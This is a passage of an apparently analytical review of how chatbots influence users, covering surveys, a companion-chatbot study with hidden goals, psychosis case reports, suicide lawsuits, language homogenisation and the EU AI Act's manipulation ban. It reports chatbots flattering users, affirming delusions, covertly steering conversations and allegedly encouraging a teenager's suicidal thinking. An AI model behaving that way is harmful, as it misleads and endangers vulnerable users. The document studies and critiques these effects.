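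Neither result measures harm. The first is an opinion about strangers, and the second requires users to know how their friendships would have gone without a chatbot. Satisfaction doesn't measure harm either. Most young people in the RAND survey called the advice helpful, but the researchers warned that these ratings may reflect flattery rather than the quality of the guidance (HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026)).

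Uswitch announced that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million people in Britain. Users themselves decided whether the advice was wrong and had caused a problem, and the most common problem among those Advanced Television lists was embarrassment. A figure like this shows that many people blame a chatbot for something, but it can't establish how much harm chatbots cause.

Surveys are better at describing the circumstances in which people use chatbots. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 12% of British children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to. In a small survey of Americans who had used AI for mental health, 17% said they would have nobody else to turn to, while 74% had friends, family or a professional (Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*). The worry that chatbots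 replace other people applies mainly to those who have someone else to turn to.

### What interviews and diaries add

An interview can show what a person meant by a survey answer. The sociologist Mark Carrigan criticises Ofcom's 2026 report on adults for equating conversation with companionship (Carrigan, in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*). One person Ofcom interviewed works from home with only a dog for company and spends most of the day typing. A questionnaire might classify this person as seeking a companion, but the interview suggests they miss the small exchanges of an office, a different need that may call for a different remedy.

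In a diary study, people make brief notes soon after each conversation, so they don't have to reconstruct a month from memory. Researchers can then ask about particular entries. Stored chats can serve a similar purpose, as in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, by Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026). Over a month, 22 adults spent about 75 hours in total talking to Day, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the participants did not know about.

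In the interviews afterwards, participants picked out memorable moments and looked at chats from other people in the study. The researchers then showed them Day's instructions, its goals and the profile it had built of them. This order lets a researcher compare what people noticed during the month with how they interpreted it after seeing this material.

Participants described a mix of leading and being led. They set boundaries and could leave whenever they wanted, while Day introduced topics and pressed some of them. Yun and colleagues conclude that control emerged turn by turn. They describe it by asking who forms an intention, who carries it out, who adapts and who sets limits, each of which can be the person, the chatbot or both. For example, a user might choose to talk about work, and the chatbot might then turn the conversation to her feelings about it.

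Day's manner affected how much intention people saw in it. When it kept asking how something had made them feel, some felt pushed. When it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." Seeing the hidden goals made some participants feel more in control but left others disenchanted.

That reaction shows that people can enjoy a month of conversation without knowing what is steering it. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the steering changed their beliefs or decisions. Participants may also have remembered the conversations differently after reading, for example, that Day was told to probe their feelings. With 22 people, the researchers can describe kinds of reaction but not how common each is. They propose "transparency-on-demand", which would let users see a chatbot's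 goals and memory when they ask. A randomised trial could test whether that leaves people freer or only makes the conversation less enjoyable.

### Psychiatric cases and health records

Interviews with ordinary users rarely reach people who have become seriously ill. Psychiatrists began discussing the danger in 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it, and psychosis is a loss of touch with reality that can include delusions.

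In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with medication but later had another episode. She had also been sleeping very little, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had a history of depression and anxiety, any of which could have contributed. The case shows that a chatbot can affirm a delusion as it develops, but not whether she would have fallen ill anyway.

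In another published case, a 60-year-old man in the United States wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. The poisoning is enough to explain his psychosis, even if the chatbot was not agreeable. His doctors could not see the original chat, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him or whether it had warned him.

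Case reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because the cases that doctors write up and journals publish are chosen for being striking or new. Health records give a broader view. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions.

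The true number could be higher, since staff may not ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed a delusion with a chatbot does not show that the chatbot made it worse. The search covered only people already in psychiatric care, so it does not measure the rate among the general public. It does show that such cases appear in psychiatric records as well as in news stories and volunteered chat logs.

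Dependence on a chatbot is harder to document than delusions. The main diagnostic manuals do not recognise it as a disorder, so clinicians have no agreed threshold at which frequent use becomes an illness. If a clinician notes that a patient talks to a chatbot all night, the habit might be a cause of insomnia or a way of coping with it.

### Allegations in lawsuits

Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users, and Kirk and colleagues mention these lawsuits among the reasons for studying attachment to AI. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that his attachment to one of its characters had contributed to his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established what caused his death.

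In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot may recommend a helpline one day and say something dangerous the next. Each side's lawyers choose the passages that best support their case, so the full transcript is better evidence than either the complaint or the company's reply. Lawsuits can lead to the release of transcripts and internal company documents that no researcher could otherwise obtain.

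Even a full transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what a parent said that evening or what the person had already decided. If a case reaches a verdict, an American civil court decides whether the claim is more likely true than not and whether the company is legally responsible. A settlement usually leaves both questions undecided, and neither outcome provides an estimate of how many other users are at risk.

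### Mutual reinforcement, or an illness already under way

The main hypothesis about these cases is that a vulnerable person and an agreeable chatbot reinforce each other. Suppose a man who has hardly slept suspects that his neighbours are sending him signals. He asks a chatbot about a light that flickered twice, and it treats the suspicion as reasonable. He returns with more examples, and the next replies are likely to build on what he has already written. He becomes more certain and spends more time with the chatbot. He avoids his sister because she tells him he is imagining things, and so loses the person most likely to correct him. If the chatbot has a memory, the next conversation may start from the same story.

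Each step is plausible, and researchers have observed several of them separately. Logs of delusional conversations contain a lot of affirmation, and in models of belief spirals, selective replies could mislead even a careful reasoner. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten AI systems in 180 conversations involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) reports that about one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, and that harmful replies became more likely as the conversations went on. The conversations had at most ten prompts and the testers were not ill, so the test provides evidence for the chatbot's part in the loop but not for the person's.

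The rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep three hours a night and write constantly, and someone developing schizophrenia often withdraws from friends months before a doctor makes a diagnosis. A chatbot can reply at any hour, for as long as the person wants to talk. Patients also had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, so a chatbot may only supply the subject of a delusion that the illness caused.

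Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have the average risk, about 300,000 of them will develop one in a year even if chatbots have no effect. Some will have been talking to ChatGPT as they became ill, and their families will find the conversations. But sceptics cannot conclude from this that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause 15,000 extra cases a year, and researchers could not distinguish those from the other 300,000 using case reports, however many they collected.

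The two explanations are compatible. An illness may begin for other reasons and lead a person to a chatbot, which then makes the delusion more elaborate or delays treatment. This seems the most likely account of many published cases, including that of the woman who wrote to her dead brother. In such cases the chatbot's behaviour would matter even if chatbots never made a healthy person psychotic, because someone can lose a job or a marriage when treatment is delayed by several weeks.

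Combining health records with dated chats could help researchers separate the explanations. If illness alone drives the pattern, symptoms should usually appear before heavy use, and patients who use a blunt chatbot should do about as well as those who use a flattering one. If the chatbot adds to the illness, delusions should worsen more after affirming replies, and fewer patients should deteriorate after a company makes its model less agreeable. The Danish notes were not written for this purpose and seldom record which model a patient used, so clinicians would have to start asking patients about it.

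## Changes in language and culture across populations

A trial can show that a chatbot changes its users a little on average, but not that a population has started to talk or think more alike. Friends, books and local newspapers influence people in different directions, and many of these effects cancel out. A few similar chatbots with more than a billion users may push most of them the same way, so a change too small to notice in one person could become visible in a whole language. The lock-in hypothesis is a similar prediction about beliefs.

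Trials on individuals miss changes across a population partly because variety can only be measured across a collection of texts. Every story in a collection can improve while the stories become more alike. People in the control group may also pick up words from chatbot users around them, which would hide part of the effect. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues simulated a social network in which one highly connected speaker keeps using a new word. The word spread even to people with no direct contact with that speaker.

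Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, show how variety depends on the share of people who use the same AI, *x*. They measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen texts:

variety = (1 − *x*)²*h* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*m* + *x*²*a*

Here *h* is the average difference between two texts written without AI, *a* the difference between two written with it, and *m* the difference between one of each. Suppose *h* and *m* are 0.6 and *a* is 0.4. Variety is then 0.6 − 0.2*x*², where *x* is the share of people using the AI. Variety falls by 0.002 when the first 10% of people adopt the AI and by 0.038, or 19 times as much, when the last 10% do. Average quality changes by the same amount with each 10%, so early users would see the benefits long before anyone could measure the loss of variety.

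### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

The best evidence that chatbots change how people talk comes from podcasts. Yakura and colleagues collected 1.4 million English-language episodes, and the 2026 version of their paper covers 2017 to April 2026. To find words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had GPT models edit scientific abstracts, e-mails, school essays and other texts written before ChatGPT's release, with requests such as "Please polish this text". They gave high scores to words that became more common in the edited versions. "Delve" scored at or near the top with the early models.

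They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend as that word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They included only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms, whose use ChatGPT might also have changed.

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release, compared with the control | In the last six months of data |
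|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The 44% rise has an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%. Use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became less common.

The use of "delve" declined after newer models began to use it less and the press had made it a well-known sign of AI writing. Less exposure alone might have returned the word to its old level, but it fell below that. Yakura and colleagues therefore plausibly suggest that speakers now avoid it so they don't sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common.

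A host who reads out a script written by ChatGPT can use its vocabulary without having adopted it. The researchers therefore kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges, and removed speech that sounded scripted using a program that was trained on human ratings and was about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were still scripted, "delve" would have had to become more than five times as common in them to explain the whole 44% rise. That is possible, since use of the word also rose sharply in scientific writing, but the filter would have had to miss a lot of scripted speech.

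The researchers found no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, which makes ordinary fashion a less likely explanation. Words such as "gpu" also became more common as people talked more about AI, but "meticulous" is unrelated to the subject. It is still unclear from the timing whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from articles that a chatbot had helped to write, or from each other.

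An experiment with 496 people showed that conversation with a chatbot can by itself change which words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. The experiment tested common words after a few minutes, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't show that people keep using rare words for months.

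Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reached a similar but weaker result in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They compared 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, with about 11 million words in each period. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common. The weighted average use of these words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by 3%, which was not significant. Individual words were too rare for firm conclusions. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be due to chance, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common.

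The change in written language is broader but harder to interpret. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave a GPT model the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with this meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common in news on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. However, the overused words became less common in eight languages.

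News organisations may publish text that a chatbot wrote, so these figures do not show that journalists' own vocabulary changed. Conference talks are weak evidence for a similar reason, since speakers often prepare them in writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and talks. People do not always adopt the words that models use unusually often. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, one such word, "emphasize", became slightly less common.

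### Does AI help make writing more alike?

Most experiments find that people who get ideas or text from the same AI produce more similar work. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), raters judged stories to be more creative when the writers had seen AI ideas, but those stories were also more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays written with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were significantly more alike than unaided ones on eight of ten topics, though each group wrote only ten essays per topic.

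Some of the most striking figures on how AI affects variety are easy to overgeneralize. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes, as an extreme case, a toy-design task in which only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety as essays by GPT-4. That comparison leaves out people who write with AI and edit the result, a gap that *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds in most of the studies it reviews.

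In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write advertisements for a camera. Half could use an AI assistant however they liked, and most of these asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and several stories began with "I woke up". People's revisions made the texts much more varied, though on most measures they were still less varied than texts by people who wrote without the assistant.

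The researchers also paid half of the participants for originality and half for technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus led to more varied advertisements. The stories showed the same tendency, but the difference could have been due to chance. People paid for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. An experiment that pays a flat fee may therefore overstate how uniform writing becomes in a competitive market, and understate it for routine e-mails, where people don't want originality.

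The effect also depends on which part of the work the AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some received metaphors from an AI, while others thought of their own and used the AI only to help explain them. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the rest of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

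| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Help with the explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Suggesting metaphors reduced their variety in both groups. Help with explanations made the explanations more alike but had no detectable effect on the metaphors. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas erased the extra variety that non-native speakers contribute. The table is consistent with that conclusion, but the gap between the two groups did not shrink by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.28).

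Uniformity may also favour one culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles and saved the Americans more effort. Writers whose usual style differs from the model's have to reject more suggestions to keep their own.

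Designers can reduce the loss of variety. Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work on short stories and scientific hypotheses between people and AI. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when people could develop ideas with the AI step by step and the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a chatbot asked people questions about their product ideas instead of supplying ideas, and their revised ideas were more varied than their first ones. That comparison does not show how much of the increase came from the chatbot rather than from a second round of thinking.

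### Do different models give different answers?

People could restore variety by using several models if the models differed enough. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto about success and wealth.

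These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Two product descriptions for the same phone case share many words even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither team collected answers from people.

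Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original study's main example, in which models' metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They found many rarer comparisons, including pickpockets and glaciers, and showed that changing the prompt increases variety. Even so, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors they collected from 15 models compared time to a river, so a person who simply asks for a metaphor about time will probably get a river, whichever model they use.

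### Have online texts become more uniform?

The evidence for narrowing is much weaker outside experiments. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined a study by Liu of 6.06 million comments on two political Reddit forums. The earlier study had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Like most work in this field, it measured similarity by having a language model turn each comment into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists.

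The model used in that study gives longer texts more similar lists, whatever they are about. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments to 10 words and then to 150, the longer versions scored as more alike, and the difference was eight times the change the first study had reported. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. On this measure, the shrinking appeared as growing variety and its end as a break in the trend. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals.

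After the researchers corrected for length, neither political camp had become more uniform since ChatGPT's release. They also found no narrowing in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment remained after the researchers' checks, because random assignment had made the comparison fair. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts in which Sourati and others did find that AI makes writing more uniform and less complex while leaving the core content the same. Such studies should report whether text length also changed.

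The experiments and the forum results can both be right. In an experiment, everyone in the AI group uses the same tool for the same task. If 20% of the comments in a forum are written with AI's help, only 4% of random pairs are made up of two such comments, and even those two may be about different subjects. A real loss of variety could therefore be undetectable until far more people use AI to write.

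### Do habits from chatbots carry over to people?

Chatbots might also change how people treat each other. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "norm leakage" for communication habits that people pick up with AI and carry over to other people. A user gives a chatbot a curt order and gets a pleasant, obedient reply. With practice, curtness becomes a habit, and the user may start to get irritated with colleagues who object or want an explanation. Flattery could strengthen the habit because the chatbot never asks for an apology. Schneier on Security's *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* raised a similar worry earlier.

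*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations between people and AI. A classifier rated 81.5% of users as blunt, 5.6% as polite and 0.9% as rude. Blunt means giving commands without softening them, as people have long done with search engines.

Several experiments show that an interaction with AI can carry over into how people act later in the same session. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had 1,261 participants across two experiments work on a creative task with a partner and then rate an unrelated person's work. According to Gu and colleagues, the partner was always GPT-4, but some participants believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI gave harsher ratings (*d* = 0.24). The quality of the partner's work cannot explain the difference, but the experiments do not show whether knowing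 the partner was an AI made people harsher or believing it was human made them kinder.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) has the same problem. About 150 people wrote to a subordinate who had made a mistake, and those who had just blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion than those who had praised it. The difference may be due as much to praise making people gentler as to blame making them harsher.

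Other studies suggest that the result depends on how the machine behaves:

- In the economic games of *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, both cooperative and uncooperative behaviour by bots carried over to how players treated people afterwards. The behaviour of human partners carried over too. Playing with bots also reduced players' empathic concern.
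- Longoni (2025), in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, reports that people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish human wrongdoers.
- A robot that seemed emotional led people to see other humans as less human, but PsyPost reports that the effect reversed when the robot had abilities such as X-ray vision, perhaps because people no longer compared themselves with it.

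A mood or expectation that lasts a few minutes does not show that someone has formed a habit. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a sceptical review, describes it as unclear whether the way people treat AI assistants affects how they treat other people. Most people already speak differently to a child, a judge and a dog, and they may keep a separate manner for chatbots. In the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, users became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but the trial did not test whether they treated anyone worse.

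The Oxford Internet Institute planned a longer test, *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a randomised trial scheduled for January to December 2026 that follows people for several months. It examines whether using language models changes how people see others and how inclined they are to help or harm them. It also tests whether chatbots that seem female and chatbots that seem male have different effects on beliefs about women and men. A trial like this can detect new habits in individuals, but it cannot show what happens when a person's colleagues and friends have all acquired the same habit, for example when they have all stopped saying "please" and no longer expect to hear it.

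### Designs for studying whole populations

Researchers studying a whole population need another population, another period or another set of words for comparison. Each comparison requires an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The same population before and after a date | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else relevant changed at that date, including the measure |
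| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of unaffected places or words | The mix would have kept following the same path, and the event did not affect it |
| Staggered access | Places that get a chatbot earlier or later | The order has nothing to do with where change was already coming, and the effects do not spread to places still waiting |
| Outage or ban | Users who lose access and similar users who keep it | The two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and few people switch to a substitute |

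The Reddit study shows how easily an interrupted time series can mislead. Comment length had stopped falling before ChatGPT's release, but the analysis assumed the decline would have continued and treated the departure from it as an effect of ChatGPT. Liu and Shu also ran the test on artificial data in which nothing changed. They found a significant shift in 10 to 15% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test.

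Staggered access provides stronger evidence if the order is random. An education ministry could introduce a writing assistant in randomly chosen school districts a year before the others, then compare the variety of pupils' essays between the two groups. Randomising whole districts lets the effects spread among classmates as they normally would. However, the researchers would need many districts, and pupils who already use ChatGPT at home would shrink the difference between the groups.

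Users do not choose when an AI service goes down, which makes outages useful for studying how people write without its help. But an outage of a few hours probably can't show whether months of use have changed people's vocabulary, because they still remember the words they learned from it.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023 and lasted about four weeks, has the same limitation. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software developers, comparing how their activity changed in Italy with how it changed in France or Portugal over the same weeks. If activity fell by 8% in Italy and 3% in France, for example, the researchers would attribute 5 percentage points of Italy's decline to the ban.

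Even for programming, the ban was only a partial test because, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) points out that ChatGPT was so new that losing it might not have measurably affected productivity. A change in language or manners would take longer to appear and to fade, so finding no effect in those four weeks would be weak evidence against one. A ban today would affect many more people, but they would also have many more chatbots to switch to.

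## When influence is a harm, and what the law says

Teaching, therapy and good advice all change people, usually on purpose. Influence can mean a doctor persuading a patient to quit smoking or a swindler persuading someone to hand over their savings. Researchers can use trials and conversation logs to measure how much a chatbot changes its users. Whether the change harms them also depends on which kinds of influence are wrong, and people disagree about that.

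### Five tests and three chatbots

Five tests for harmful influence come up repeatedly, and three invented chatbots show where the tests give different results. A debunking chatbot argues a believer out of a conspiracy theory. A flattering chatbot tells the woman who quarrelled with her brother that she did nothing wrong. A partisan chatbot includes arguments for a policy its owner favours, without telling anyone.

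| Influence is harmful if | Debunking chatbot | Flattering chatbot | Partisan chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person ends up with false beliefs | No | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Not if it sticks to facts |
| It bypasses the person's reasoning | Mostly no | Unclear | Not if the arguments are sound |
| It is hidden | Not if the chatbot states its aim | Partly | Yes |
| The person would reject it on reflection | Depends when you ask | Depends on the person | Probably yes |
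| The person becomes dependent | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |

The truth test works well for the debunking chatbot, because the facts about most conspiracy theories are settled. It helps little with the partisan chatbot, because a policy such as universal basic income is neither true nor false, and a company can argue for it using only accurate statements. A selection of accurate statements can still mislead, but judging whether it does requires knowing what a fair selection would include.

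Asking whether influence bypasses reasoning does not clearly separate argument from flattery. Batista and Griffiths' model suggests that an agreeable chatbot can mislead someone whose reasoning is sound. When a debunking chatbot makes many factual claims in a few minutes, the believer has no time to check them and may be deferring to the chatbot more than reasoning with it.

The secrecy test counts most clearly against the partisan chatbot, even though eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions. The objection is that the company used people for its own purposes without their agreement. Someone who secretly reads your diary wrongs you in a similar way, even if it has no further effect on you. The secrecy test also counts against a chatbot that covertly corrects conspiracy theories, although that chatbot would pass the truth test.

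The result of the reflection test depends on when people reflect and what they know. A believer might refuse beforehand to be argued out of a theory but be grateful afterwards. The woman might enjoy the chatbot's support until she learned that it would have told her brother the same thing.

Dependence is not always harmful either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but have lost nothing that matters to their judgement or values. They also accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to an authority. Dependence is more worrying if it weakens a person's ability to judge for themselves, or if a company can exploit it by raising prices.

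No single test gives a sensible answer for all three chatbots. The best objection to the partisan one is its secrecy, while the objection to flattery has to be based mainly on its effects on people.

### A working definition of manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation without defining the word. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* supply a definition that combines several of the tests. They describe manipulative techniques as aiming to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. In persuasion, by contrast, the aims are open, the information is accurate and people are left able to weigh it.

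On this account, manipulation is usually but not always hidden, and the ban can cover influence that people notice but cannot resist. Hidden techniques are not always manipulative. For example, a language course could use subliminal cues if it explained them and the learner freely agreed.

The guidelines also associate persuasion with benefits for both sides, which is a doubtful requirement. A candidate who openly asks for your vote may gain far more from it than you do without manipulating you.

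### The case for restriction

Companies know much more about the interaction than users do. A company can compare two versions of a chatbot on millions of people, while a user sees one version and cannot tell how she would have acted with the other. Glickman and Sharot found that people are also poor judges of how much a system has influenced them, which matters because consent to influence means little if people cannot detect it.

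Competition may not stop chatbots from flattering people, because many people pick a flattering chatbot when they have the choice, and a company that stops flattering may lose customers to one that carries on. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Small average effects do not rule out the need for regulation, because a few people may be severely harmed. Countries restrict many medicines that are safe for most patients. Some of the harm also falls on people who did not choose the chatbot, such as the brother whose sister was advised not to apologise.

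In a California Senate press release, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan made the stronger claim that these platforms "are designed to create dependency". Companies do set targets for daily use, but the published evidence shows more clearly that they want people to return than that they want people to depend on a chatbot. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes chatbots trapping vulnerable people in a feedback loop that reinforces harmful beliefs. That is plausible, but case reports cannot establish how often it happens.

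### The case for leaving adults to choose

Companionship can be worth having even if it doesn't improve scores on loneliness questionnaires. We don't ask football supporters or novel readers to prove that their hobby makes them healthier. Most trials so far have found little or no average harm.

Affirmation can also help people. A woman whose partner belittled her for years may need to hear that she was right to leave, and she may well have been right. A regulator can't tell her conversation from the one about the brother by counting compliments. A rule against excessive warmth towards adults would require officials to decide how much warmth is good for them, and few people would give the state that power over their friendships. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could describe quite precisely what they were losing.

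This argument is strongest when adults know what they are getting. It does not support the partisan chatbot, whose users never chose to hear the owner's views. Rules against concealment are therefore easier to justify than rules against affection or praise, because they make informed choices possible without overruling anyone's choice.

### When the chatbot changes what people want

The argument from choice takes people's preferences as given, but a chatbot may change them. Suppose 100 people get a companion chatbot. Beforehand 20 wanted one, and a year later 60 are glad to have it. Perhaps 40 people discovered something valuable, as people do when they learn to like opera. Or perhaps the chatbot created the need it now satisfies. A satisfaction survey would give the same result in both cases.

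Relying on the original preferences is no better, because the 40 converts did not yet know what a companion was like. None of the eight rules Carroll and colleagues compared avoids this problem.

Suppose a regulator therefore takes the chatbot away from the 60 against their wishes, for their own good. That is paternalism, and it takes more to justify it than showing that a product shaped their wishes. Parents, advertisements and old friends shape everyone's wishes, so if shaped wishes did not count, hardly any would. Officials may also be wrong about what is good for people they have never met. Protecting the brother is a different issue, because stopping one person from harming another is not paternalism.

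A company can get better evidence about what users want while leaving the decision to them. It could let them set limits in advance, such as no conversations after midnight. It could also have them go two weeks without the chatbot, explain what determines the chatbot's replies, and then ask again whether they want to use it. If they still do, that is a much better reason not to intervene than a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation. These measures may come too late for a person in a psychotic episode, and the case for intervening is far stronger.

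### The companies' power, and the limits of disclosure

A few companies decide how chatbots talk to more than a billion people, and they can change it quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions in a single night, altering more private conversations at once than any newspaper owner could.

Companies can't avoid this power by making a neutral chatbot. If someone asks how to pay for a father's care, the reply has to mention some options before others and leave some out. But a company can be open about its choices by publishing the chatbot's instructions and letting outsiders test whether the answers match them. Users can in principle switch to a competitor, though they may lose years of stored conversations, and rival models often give similar answers. Letting a government make these choices would not remove the danger, because a state that dictates what chatbots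 say about politics has at least as much power as a company.

Disclosure is the remedy that interferes least with people's choices, and its effect depends on what the company discloses.

- **That the speaker is an AI.** This prevents impersonation, but it does not make people more sceptical. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the label "AI" made people more willing to change their answers.
- **That the chatbot is biased.** This made a chatbot less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, but warnings about biased writing assistants did not help.
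- **That the chatbot is trying to persuade.** The open conversation about basic income changed people's views even though they recognised its purpose.

Disclosure can therefore make influence fairer without making it weaker. It also helps people who never read the notice, because journalists and researchers can check a company's published policy against the chatbot's behaviour. It helps least when someone is already attached to a chatbot, because most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software.

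### The European ban

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines two days later, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but did not change the wording on manipulation. The new bans apply from December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

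To apply the manipulation ban, an authority has to establish four things:

1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
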